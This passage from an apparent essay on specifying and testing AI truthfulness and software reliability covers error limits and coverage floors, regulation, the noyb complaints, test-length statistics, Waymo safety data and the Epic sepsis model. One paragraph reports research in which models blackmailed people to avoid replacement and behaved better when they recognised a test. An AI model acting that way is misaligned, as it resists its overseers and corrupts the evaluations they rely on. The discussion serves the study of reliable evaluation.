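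True statements can also mislead by leaving something out. "This tablet will relieve your headache" may be true but dangerous to a patient taking another medicine that reacts with the tablet. Evans and colleagues call a system "broadly truthful" if, among other things, it avoids misleading people with true statements, but they consider this standard too vague to enforce fairly. Their own standard covers only falsehoods and almost never requires a system to volunteer information. To deal with omissions, they suggest that users ask follow-up questions, such as whether a day of independent research would change the user's mind. A truthful system would then have to disclose the omission or refuse to answer, and a refusal would look suspicious.

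But the patient with the headache has no reason to ask. An engineer writing requirements for one stated purpose can do better by listing what an answer must contain. If every answer that recommends a medicine must mention its known reactions with the patient's other medicines, a tester can check for that omission, though not for omissions that nobody foresaw.

### Negligent falsehoods

No system can avoid every falsehood, and the people who judge it will not always know what is true. Evans and colleagues therefore propose that AI systems avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that the system could feasibly have recognised as such.

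One of their methods for identifying negligent falsehoods uses two scores between 0 and 1. Evaluators score a statement's accuracy using everything known by the time they judge it. A benchmark group of AI systems also scores it, to show what AI could have been expected to recognise. The statement is negligent only if both scores fall below a set threshold. Suppose a bridge collapses and, an hour later, a model tells a driver that it is open. The evaluators give the statement a score near 0, but benchmark systems working from that morning's information might give it 0.95, so the statement is false but not negligent. If the road authority had announced the closure a week earlier, the benchmark score would also be low. The developer could not then use the model's lack of access to the announcement as an excuse if the model should reasonably have had it.

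The benchmark deliberately does not depend on how capable the particular system is, because companies could otherwise escape blame by deploying weak systems. The threshold can vary with the context and rise as AI improves. A statement that is more than 50% likely to be true may still fail if the system expressed far more confidence in it than was justified.

Negligence is a good test for assigning blame, but a safety target is meant to limit harm whether or not anyone is to blame. A wrong drug dose is just as dangerous even if every other AI system would have made the same mistake. Evans and colleagues accept that some uses may need a fixed minimum level of truthfulness, even if no AI system can yet reach it at a reasonable price. Uses in consequential settings are the obvious candidates for such a minimum.

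### Why ask more of AI, and who would judge

The law rarely punishes people for careless falsehoods, and often requires intent to deceive, proof of harm, or both. One reason Evans and colleagues give for holding AI to a higher standard is that the usual restraints on lying are weaker for AI. It may be unclear whether a model intends anything, damage to its reputation may not deter it, and its owner can plausibly call a lie an accident. Someone spreading lies on a large scale also normally needs accomplices, any of whom might expose the scheme, but automation removes that need.

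The other reason is that a high standard should be less burdensome for software than for people. Developers could record a system's statements and check them later, but doing this to people would be intolerable surveillance. Software may eventually avoid mistakes that even careful experts make, and people may care less about protecting its freedom to lie than a person's. Part of this is a prediction. Evans and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that nobody yet knew how to build systems that would consistently meet high standards.

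They propose two kinds of judge. Certifiers would assess a system before its release, and adjudicators would rule on statements that people challenge afterwards. Companies, government agencies or existing standards bodies could fill either role, as could a decentralised group like Wikipedia's editors. Certifiers can choose difficult questions, but a system might behave differently with them than with the public. They must also make sure the released system is the one they examined. Adjudicators deal with real conversations, but they need good records and usually see only what someone complains about. Software could screen most statements to save money, leaving expert panels to investigate the doubtful ones.

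Evaluators also need to understand a subject at least as well as the system they are judging. In 2021, Evans and colleagues could assume that a group of human experts met this condition on almost any question. They expected that to change, and that people would then have to rely on trusted AI systems to judge other systems.

### An error limit needs a coverage floor

A useful requirement needs a minimum share of questions answered as well as a maximum share of false assertions, because a system that declines every question asserts nothing false. Suppose the limits are that at most 3% of assertions may be false and at least 75% of questions must be answered. Three systems receive the same 1,000 questions, and each answer makes one assertion.

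| | System A | System B | A system that always declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 1,000 | 800 | 0 |
| Wrong answers | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Share of assertions false | 10% | 2.5% | No assertions to count |
| Share of questions answered | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| Error limit of 3% | Fails | Meets | Meets |
| Coverage floor of 75% | Meets | Meets | Fails |

Only the coverage floor rules out a system that always declines to answer. Together, the two limits ensure at least 728 correct answers to the 1,000 questions, because a system that answers the minimum of 750 may get at most 22 wrong.

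System A cannot pass simply by declining more often. If it declined 250 questions at random, it would still get about 75 of the other 750 wrong, or 10%. To pass while still answering 750, it would have to decline at least 78 of the 100 questions it now gets wrong.

If System B is System A with the option to decline, its 200 refusals prevented 80 wrong answers but withheld 120 correct ones. Declining is then worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than one and a half times as much harm as a correct one does good, which is probably true for drug doses but not for film recommendations.

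A developer could also meet both limits without making the system better. If System A added three obvious truths to each answer, it would make 4,000 assertions, and the same 100 would be false. Its error rate would fall to 2.5% and it would pass. Evans and colleagues warn of this tactic and suggest combining several measures. The requirement could instead limit the share of answers that contain any false claim, although this might discourage useful detail.

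A system can also get round the limits by hedging. "The dose may be 5 milligrams, but sources differ" looks like an answer but asserts very little. Evans and colleagues would permit almost any claim with enough caveats, and they expect annoyed users to choose systems that hedge less. But a nurse usually cannot choose the hospital's software. In such settings, an answer should count towards coverage only if it commits to something a reader could act on.

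Finally, a total doesn't show which patients the refusals concern, just as an average miss rate doesn't show how many misses happen in heavy rain. All 200 of System B's refusals might concern children. The hospital could prevent this by setting a separate floor and error limit for each group of patients.

### What governments require

Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, sets two principles for language models that US federal agencies buy, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the director of the Office of Management and Budget, explains how agencies must apply them. Under the truth-seeking principle, models must be truthful when users ask for factual information or analysis. They must also "prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry,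 and objectivity" and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

The memo required agencies to write compliance with the principles into new contracts from 11 December 2025 and to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. The Department of Energy (2026) implemented the memo through an acquisition letter in May. The memo doesn't apply to national security systems, though it encourages agencies to follow it for those systems too, and it will lapse in December 2027 unless the director decides otherwise.

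The principle is incomplete as a specification because it sets neither a maximum error rate nor a minimum coverage. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. Agencies may also ask for benchmark scores on accuracy or honesty, but the memo sets no passing score, so System A could qualify as easily as System B. The memo directs agencies to make compliance a condition of payment, so that they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. An agency could also write its own limits on errors and coverage into the contract.

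China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. An April draft would have required generated content to be true and accurate. The final version instead requires providers to take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable, and to improve the truth and accuracy of their training data. These are duties of effort, so a provider can comply even when some answers are false.

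*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), from China's cybersecurity standards committee, requires at least 90% of a sample of outputs to be acceptable and allows a model to refuse no more than 5% of a set of questions that it ought to answer. These two requirements have the same structure as an error limit with a coverage floor. But "acceptable" means free of a list of risks that begins with violations of "core socialist values", so the 90% requirement measures something quite different from truth. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

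European data protection law required accuracy long before chatbots existed. Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) obliges companies to ensure that the personal data they process is accurate and up to date (Euronews, 2025). It covers only information about identifiable people, but it sets no acceptable error rate, so a company could not defend a false statement about someone by showing that 97% of its statements are true.

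The best-known test of the principle is a complaint described in noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025). Noyb, a privacy campaign group, filed it with the Norwegian regulator on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who had asked ChatGPT what it knew about him. ChatGPT falsely replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder a third and received a 21-year prison sentence, but it correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. If a tester measured the share of claims that were false, the correct details would lower the error rate, and an invented murder conviction would count the same as a wrong date of birth. A requirement for such a system needs stricter limits for more harmful errors, as the FAA has for aircraft failures.

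An earlier noyb complaint, filed in April 2024, concerned a wrong date of birth. ChatGPT had repeatedly given the wrong birthday for a public figure instead of responding that it lacked the information, according to The Star's *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024). OpenAI said it could not correct the data and could only block it in response to certain prompts. Blocking forces the system to abstain, which would satisfy a requirement that covers only the system's output. Noyb argues that the GDPR also applies to false data that remains inside the system.

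OpenAI also warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes. In its *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024), a taskforce of the European Data Protection Board, where national regulators coordinate their work, found that such measures help prevent misunderstanding but are "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB*.

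OpenAI told Euronews that the Holmen complaint concerned a version of ChatGPT from before it added online search. Ireland's Data Protection Commission now leads the case, which noyb still listed as pending in late November 2026. The regulator may first have to settle whether an invented statement about a real person is personal data at all. Meyerdierks and Jansen raise this question in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026) and suggest that the answer depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a report on five years of supervising AI, has sections on subjects including transparency, legal basis and children, but none on accuracy.

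Italy's regulator had acted sooner, fining OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 for several breaches of the GDPR. The Court of Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. It ruled that Ireland's regulator had become responsible for the case before Italy's decided it, and it did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law (ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026)). *Establish, Then Escape* (2026) argues that Ireland's regulator may have no power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment, in which case nobody could punish that conduct.

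### Whether an official standard invites political control

Governments have obvious reasons to want a say in what counts as true. Evans and colleagues compare the worst outcome of government control to the Ministry of Truth in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and describe how it might happen without a dramatic seizure of power. A government could appoint sympathetic judges, whose early rulings become precedents or are used to approve the AI systems that help with later rulings. The original bias would then persist long after the judges have gone.

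Existing rules illustrate the worry. The American principles come from an order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, and the agencies that decide whether a model respects "historical accuracy" answer to the president who signed it. In China, the same set of measures requires both accuracy and political conformity.

In reply, Evans and colleagues would confine penalties mainly to egregious falsehoods and let AI systems express almost any opinion with suitable caveats. A model could say that the earth seems flat to it, if it added that nearly every scientist disagrees. If a standard banned certain opinions regardless of caveats, they would take that as a sign that the standard had gone wrong. They would also base rulings on evidence rather than precedent, and keep reviewing them. One faction would find it harder to control several independent judging bodies than a single one,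 but each additional body is another that a faction might capture, so they also consider decentralised bodies.

Caveats help when people honestly disagree. Evans and colleagues mention a public health agency that wanted its AI to tell people in mid-2020 that COVID-19 was airborne. Evaluators might have penalised the AI for saying so confidently, although it was true, but they could have allowed a statement that acknowledged the dispute. Caveats offer less protection against a determined government, which can change the rule that permits them. Evans and colleagues add that the standards would restrict only AI and leave people free to speak, but this is less reassuring if, as they expect, AI comes to produce a large share of all communication.

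The objection is strongest against a general standard for everything an AI system says. It matters less for a requirement about drug doses, court deadlines or account balances, where people who disagree politically can usually agree on the answer. Whoever writes such a requirement can also name the reference that settles disputes, such as a particular edition of a drug formulary, and give users a way to report mistakes in it.

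### Whether a machine that is indifferent to truth can be truthful

In *ChatGPT is Bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) use the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between liars, who care what the truth is because they want to hide it, and bullshitters, who don't care what it is. They argue that ChatGPT belongs in the second group because its designers built it to produce convincing text, not to represent the world. They dislike the word "hallucination" because it suggests that the model normally perceives the world and occasionally misperceives it, but the same process generates both its true and false sentences. If so, "truthful" may also be the wrong word for such a system.

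A system that is indifferent to truth can still be required to be truthful, because the requirement is only that it not assert falsehoods. A hospital can require a thermometer to be accurate to within a tenth of a degree, even though the thermometer doesn't care about the temperature. Hicks, Humphries and Slater, who argue that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth, accept that its sentences can be true or false. Their argument is a stronger objection to requiring honesty, because only a system with beliefs can be honest.

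A thermometer's reading depends physically on the temperature, whereas a language model's answers depend largely on what people have written. Evans and colleagues report that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, generated the claim that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. They expected larger models to keep making such mistakes if developers trained them only to imitate text, because repeating a common superstition is good imitation. Developers can also reward models for answers that human judges consider true, but this may train a model to repeat the judges' mistaken beliefs. Testers should therefore be cautious about assuming that a model that answers familiar questions correctly will do as well on unfamiliar ones.

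A more radical version of the objection holds that a language model asserts nothing, so there would be no errors to limit. But a requirement can define an assertion as whatever a reader would reasonably take as one. The European taskforce took a similar view. According to the law firm William Fry, it accepted that the purpose of processing data for ChatGPT was to train the model, not to provide accurate information, but it was concerned that users might take invented output as fact. Holmen likewise said he was most scared that someone could read the story and believe it.

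## Working out how much testing a claim needs

Once a requirement contains a number, testers need to know how many uses without a failure would show that a system meets it. Suppose the system fails with probability *r* on each use, and the uses are independent. It then gets through *n* uses without a failure with probability (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which for small *r* is very close to e<sup>−*rn*</sup>. To claim with confidence *C* that the failure rate is below *r*, testers need a clean run so long that a system failing at rate *r* would manage it with a probability of only 1 − *C*. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for *n* gives

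*n* = −ln(1 − *C*) ÷ *r*

At 95% confidence the numerator is −ln(0.05), or about 3, so the test length is roughly three divided by the claimed rate. This calculation gives the 15,000 clean approaches for the braking alert.

| Claimed limit | Failure-free testing needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 2 failures in 10,000 uses | About 15,000 uses |
| 1 failure in 10,000 uses | About 30,000 uses |
| 1 failure in 10 million hours | 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years |
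| 1 failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

The 95% means that a system failing exactly at the limit would pass only one time in 20, not that the claim has a 95% probability of being true. Systems slightly better than the limit usually fail the test too. One that fails half as often as the limit allows would complete 15,000 uses without a failure only 22% of the time, and one that fails a tenth as often would do so 74% of the time. A developer who expects to pass therefore needs a system that fails far less often than the limit allows. Testers can instead use a test that allows one failure, but it has to cover about 23,700 uses, and they must choose it in advance because extending a failed test until it passes gives a bad system extra chances.

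### A million years of testing

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system whose failure could kill and which was allowed one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure would have to be about 10 billion hours. Waiting for one failure in testing would take 1.1 million years on average with a single machine, or 114 years with 10,000 machines, and they doubted that many projects could afford more than ten.

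Butler and Finelli of NASA also examined the usual shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as testing reveals it, plot how the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. In an experiment they reanalysed, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, removing 23 bugs would be enough, but the 23rd would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

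Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million executions, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together only about three times in a trillion. At one execution per second, the voted system has about a 1 in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. Without independence, that chance could be as high as 1 in 100. Engineers cannot confirm independence by testing. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two of them fail together once in 10 million hours, about a thousand times more often than if their failures were independent. Testers could run the system for 100 years and most likely never see a joint failure. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program received a million inputs each, and they failed together far more often than they would have if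 their failures were independent.

Butler and Finelli found one favourable case. A program that receives one input a day and processes it in a tenth of a second could be given enough test inputs in about 16 months. They set such programs aside because flight controls handle ten or more inputs per second. Many learned components are closer to the favourable case, since a hospital can run a prediction model over years of stored records very quickly. But somebody also has to determine whether each answer was right, which, as Butler and Finelli pointed out, often takes longer than running the program. For a learned component, this labelling usually takes the most effort in a long test.

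### What earlier evidence can add

Before testing a system, engineers usually know how it was built, who built it and how similar systems have performed. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how much testing this knowledge could replace. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it as test results arrive.

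For an observer who starts with no idea of the rate, the probability that a system runs for a further time *t*, after a time *t*<sub>0</sub> without failure, is

*t*<sub>0</sub> ÷ (*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*)

After running for 1,000 hours without failure, a system has an even chance of running for another 1,000, but only about one chance in 1,000 of running for another million. In the simplest version of the model, earlier evidence counts as extra failure-free hours added to the test time, *t*<sub>0</sub>. An engineer who wants an even chance of a million more hours, and has time to test for 1,000, therefore needs earlier evidence equivalent to 999,000 failure-free hours, with the test supplying a thousandth of the total.

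A good track record is weak evidence that the next product will meet its target. If all *n* earlier products from the same development method met their targets, an observer with no other information should estimate the chance that the next one will too as (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). After ten successes, that is 11 in 12, or an 8% chance of missing the target. Even this assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to measure how similar two programs are. They concluded that combining a track record with a long test without failures would justify somewhat stronger claims, but nothing close to one failure in a billion hours.

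Rushby and colleagues' argument from the probability that software is fault-free avoids part of this problem, but not for learned components. Littlewood and Strigini expected that proofs might one day justify a belief that software for small, well-understood problems was free of faults, although in 1993 they thought no problems yet qualified. Testers can use earlier evidence about a learned component to decide where to look for failures, but most of the support for a numerical claim has to come from samples of the component's behaviour.

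The one-in-a-billion target was reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems. Even so, they preferred to design the surrounding system so that nobody has to claim such high reliability for its software. Guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry allowed no claim better than one failure in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software, which 30,000 demands without a failure would support.

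### Parnas and the war that nobody could rehearse

All of these calculations assume that testers can reproduce the conditions of use. The software engineer David Parnas argued that they could not do so for the Strategic Defense Initiative, which followed President Reagan's call for a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The proposed system needed software to track missiles, tell warheads from decoys and assign weapons to targets. Parnas resigned from the panel advising on this software and explained why in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). He had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years and had no general objection to weapons research.

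Parnas argued that nobody could write a firm specification for missile defence software, because the enemy would decide what the warheads and decoys looked like and could change them on the day of battle. A realistic test would have required a nuclear war. The war would also be over too soon for anyone to repair the software, and in his experience military software became reliable through repairs in the field. For example, programmers travelled to Navy ships by helicopter, and computer trucks used in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. Mathematical proof would not solve the problem either, because the programs he had seen proved correct were well under 500 lines long, and a proof against a mistaken specification would not show that the defence worked.

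The panel he had left published its conclusions in December, in the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985). It conceded that only a war could test the system at full scale, and that software was running into nearly fixed limits of complexity and reliability. But it thought the system would need less testing if the weapons platforms acted mostly on their own, instead of coordinating closely as contractors had proposed. Engineers could then test small parts and infer how the whole would perform. The panel compared this with offensive missiles. If a missile hits its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can expect about the same proportion in a real attack, because one missile's malfunction does not generally cause another's. In the cases the panel examined, close coordination improved performance by only about 20%, so giving it up would sacrifice relatively little performance.

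The Eastport Study Group also had a more modest goal for early versions, which only had to make Soviet planners doubt that an attack would succeed. I think much of the disagreement comes from this difference in goals, because Parnas held the system to Reagan's promise. A claim to stop nearly all warheads needs far more evidence than a claim to stop a useful share of them.

Inferring the reliability of the whole from tests of its parts is shakier, because it depends on the parts failing independently. If three layers of defence each stop 80% of warheads in tests and their failures are independent, 8 warheads in 1,000 get through all three. If the decoys that fool one layer also fool the others, 200 get through, and an enemy would look for those decoys. Butler and Finelli's objection to voting programs applies here too.

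Learned systems share some of these problems. They also often lack specifications, usually because nobody can define a pedestrian or sepsis precisely, and only sometimes because an opponent keeps changing the inputs. Realistic testing is much easier for them. A car can drive on real roads with a person ready to take over, and a hospital can run a model silently while its doctors work as usual. Rare emergencies remain hard to rehearse. Learned systems are also very easy to repair in use, but each repair changes the system that the testers examined.

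Parnas also distrusted the AI of his time, which consisted largely of hand-written rules. Programmers added a rule whenever they found a case that the existing rules did not handle, and he complained that "one never knows when the program will fail". Learned components work differently, but their developers also proceed largely by trial and error and cannot find all the failures by inspection. Parnas's preferred remedy, careful design from a complete specification, is not available for these components. The Eastport remedy helps only if the parts differ. Thousands of cars running the same network are not independent, since an unusual road layout that causes one to make an error will probably cause the others to make it too.

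### Driverless cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the test-length formula to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's driverless car project, which later became Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously by then.

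Estimating the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. Precision depends on the number of events, and Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the rate to within 20% would require 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the rate for human drivers. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a car injures people no more often than human drivers do.

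Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the 2016 calculation. It reports 82% fewer crashes with an injury, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death, than average human drivers on surface streets in the same areas. These percentages imply roughly the following counts.

| Outcome over 271.3 million miles | Average human drivers | Waymo |
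|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any injury | 1,023 | 182 |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 |
| Deaths, at the national rate for 2013 | 3 | Not reported separately |

With 182 injury crashes, chance alone makes Waymo's rate uncertain by about 15%, far too little to explain a gap of more than fivefold. But human drivers would have only about three deaths over this distance, and an equally dangerous fleet would have none about 5% of the time. Even a record with no deaths would therefore fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's standard, and a single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. The comparison is also rough, because the national rate includes freeways, country roads and motorcycles. Waymo itself considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result on deaths.

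The injury results make a lower death rate likely. Waymo's cars have no driver who could be drunk or distracted, and they are designed to keep to the speed limit. In the company's simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But the benefit varies with the type of crash. Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. A fault that is rare but usually lethal could increase deaths while barely affecting injuries.

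The 82% figure depends partly on an estimate that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74%. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, independently examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 81% fewer injury crashes than among human drivers, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It also found 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police, but results ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS could not calculate a rate for any other company, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

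Nearly all of this evidence came after Waymo opened its service to the public. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) had warned that measuring safety accurately might be impossible until very many driverless cars were on the road.

### Freeways and recalls

The analysis covers only surface streets, so it provides no direct evidence about freeways, where speeds are higher and stopping is more dangerous. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, as Fortune (November 2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*. The company said that nobody was hurt and there were no collisions.

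An analysis of crashes would therefore have missed these incidents even if it had covered freeways. They are still failures, because a car that drives into a closed road depends on luck to avoid the workers there. Several cars also made the same mistake at the same place, whereas human drivers usually make their mistakes separately. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, November 2026) reports that Waymo had also issued two safety recalls by 30 November, one of them without a fix yet. A fleet can have a low average crash rate even if every car has a specific defect. The pause and the recalls cast little doubt on the injury figures for city streets, but they show why nobody should extend those figures to other roads or other kinds of failure.

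### When tests do not resemble use

A test supports a claim about how a system will perform in use only if the test cases are a fair sample of the situations the system will encounter. Littlewood and Strigini observed that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a failure rate from one environment to another. For learned components, this problem is called distribution shift, and a larger test does not remove it.

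The best-known example is a sepsis prediction model from Epic, an American supplier of hospital record systems. Epic developed and checked the model on about 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems. It reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, which is the probability that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who does not. Random guessing would give 0.5. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an area of 0.63. At the alert threshold examined, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients.

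Epic's sample was far too large for chance to explain the gap. The patients were different, and so was the definition of sepsis, since Epic's version relied partly on what doctors had done and billed for. There was a cleaner example of distribution shift during the pandemic. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the model's alerts at 24 hospitals in the weeks around the first wave of COVID-19. Although nobody had changed the model, the share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%.

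Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it, according to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* (2022). Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, then found another problem with earlier tests of the original model. It scored about 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded predictions made after doctors had begun to act on their suspicions, it performed no better than chance. Much of the model's accuracy seems to have come from what doctors did once they already suspected sepsis.

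A language model may recognise a test and behave differently, a problem that neither Butler and Finelli nor Littlewood and Strigini had to consider. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues placed models in a fictional company where blackmail would prevent their replacement. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed someone in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. That comparison alone cannot show whether the model's belief about the situation affected its behaviour or the reverse. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues altered how aware models were of being evaluated, and found that raising awareness reduced covert misbehaviour while lowering it had the opposite effect.

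The test-length formula assumes that the failure rate is the same in tests and in use, which may not hold if a model can detect that it is being tested. Suppose a model passes 15,000 tests but detects 90% of them and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 1,500 are informative, and they support an upper limit of 2 failures in 1,000, ten times higher than the limit testers would calculate from all 15,000. If the model detects every test, the results support no limit at all. Testers can make their cases more realistic or sample from actual use, but they also need evidence that the model cannot distinguish tests from use.

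### Why a retrained model cannot inherit its test hours

Test results describe the version that testers ran. Littlewood and Strigini noted that even a fix to conventional software might introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix could make things. The only way they saw to regain full confidence was to run the repaired software for a long time without trouble. Programmers of conventional software can at least argue that changing a few lines leaves most functions unchanged. That argument is much harder to make for a neural network, because retraining can alter every parameter.

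Even a small doubt about the new version can outweigh a long clean record. Suppose the braking alert's network has completed its 15,000 approaches and engineers then retrain it. They are 99% sure that retraining did no harm, but if it did, the new version will miss 5% of signs. Averaging over the two possibilities gives at least 5 missed signs in 10,000, which exceeds the limit of 2. The old test hours cannot remove that doubt, whatever procedure a regulator uses to approve the update.

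The test cases may still be useful. If the engineers kept their recordings, they can run the new network on the same approaches overnight. But if they used the earlier failures to guide the retraining, a better score on those recordings is no longer a fair estimate of performance on new ones. Driving is harder to replay, because a new version may brake earlier or choose another lane, and the recording then no longer shows what would have happened. In that case, engineers need a simulator and evidence that it is realistic.

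Waymo's published figures combine all of its software releases, so they are an average over several years in which the cars changed. The company says that dividing the miles by release would weaken the statistics, and that recent releases account for most of the distance. This problem is manageable for injuries, because a new release that had lost most of Waymo's advantage over human drivers would soon be noticeable. Over 5 million miles, average human drivers would have about 19 injury crashes, and a release that matched Waymo's record would have three or four. For deaths, a fleet covering 5 million miles a week would need more than a year to drive 275 million miles without one, and its software would probably have changed again by then.

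## Proving properties of a neural network

Testing samples a system's behaviour, whereas a proof can cover every input in a stated range, and engineers can run it again each time they retrain a model. For a component that must almost never fail, a proof might avoid centuries of testing. But computer scientists have disagreed since the 1970s about how much a proof can establish about a working program, and most of their arguments also apply to neural networks.

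### The dispute over program proof

McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, reports that Alan Turing and John von Neumann each proved a small program correct, Turing in the late 1940s. Thirty years later, supporters of program verification hoped to extend it to large systems. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that they would fail, because mathematicians come to believe a theorem by explaining its proof to colleagues, refereeing it, reworking it and using the result elsewhere, rather than by checking the proof's steps. Errors come to light along the way. Even so, Kempe's proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for 11 years before Heawood found the flaw.

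A proof about a program gets no such scrutiny, because it is long, shallow and dull. De Millo and his co-authors imagined a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code into an automatic verifier and gets back the message "VERIFIED" with a 20,000-line proof that nobody would read.

Some of these objections would hold even if somebody did read the proof. People start with an informal idea of what a program should do, so somebody has to translate it into a formal specification, and no proof covers that step. The specification may need a lot of detail, since the French national railway's payroll, for example, involved more than 3,000 pay rates. A proof is also valuable only if the program and the specification come from independent sources, but in practice programmers revise each in light of the other. Programs keep changing, and a proof about one version may not hold for another that differs by a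 single line. Designers who are convinced that a system cannot fail also tend to remove its safeguards, so any failure is a large one.

In a *Letter to the Editor*, Allan Pomerantz, a manager of business computing, thanked the journal for the article's explanation of why he should not look for formal proofs of his company's programs. In a later note on his own letter, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport credited the article with excellent observations. But he complained that it compared sensible engineering with a version of verification that only the most naive enthusiasts believed in, though he admitted there had been quite a few of them.

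The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program verification* (1988). People can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a running program is a physical process, and logic alone cannot guarantee what a machine will do. Fetzer concluded that a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility". *Editorial Process Verification*, a furious letter to the journal, replied that he had misrepresented the goal of verification, which was never to provide an absolute guarantee.

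In *Fetzer*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2019) gives a short counterexample to Fetzer's claim that program verification is impossible. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification. If the specification is a statement that is always true, every program satisfies it, and the proof takes one step. This refutes the claim, though only with a specification that requires nothing. Fetzer was right that a proof about a program relies on assumptions about the chip that runs it, but calculations about a bridge likewise rely on assumptions about steel, which engineers test.

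Computers can now check the long proofs that nobody reads. A proof checker is a program that compares each step of a proof with the rules of logic, so people need to read only the statement proved, not the 20,000 lines of proof. They still have to trust the checker, but it can be much smaller than the programs whose proofs it checks. Computers can also repeat a proof after every change to a program, if the proof runs quickly enough. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis predicted that no verifier would ever return "VERIFIED" for a real system. Verifiers for neural networks now return the equivalent thousands of times in a single competition, although for narrow properties. These advances do not help people turn what they want into a specification, or ensure that the specification and the program are derived independently.

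### A network small enough to check by hand

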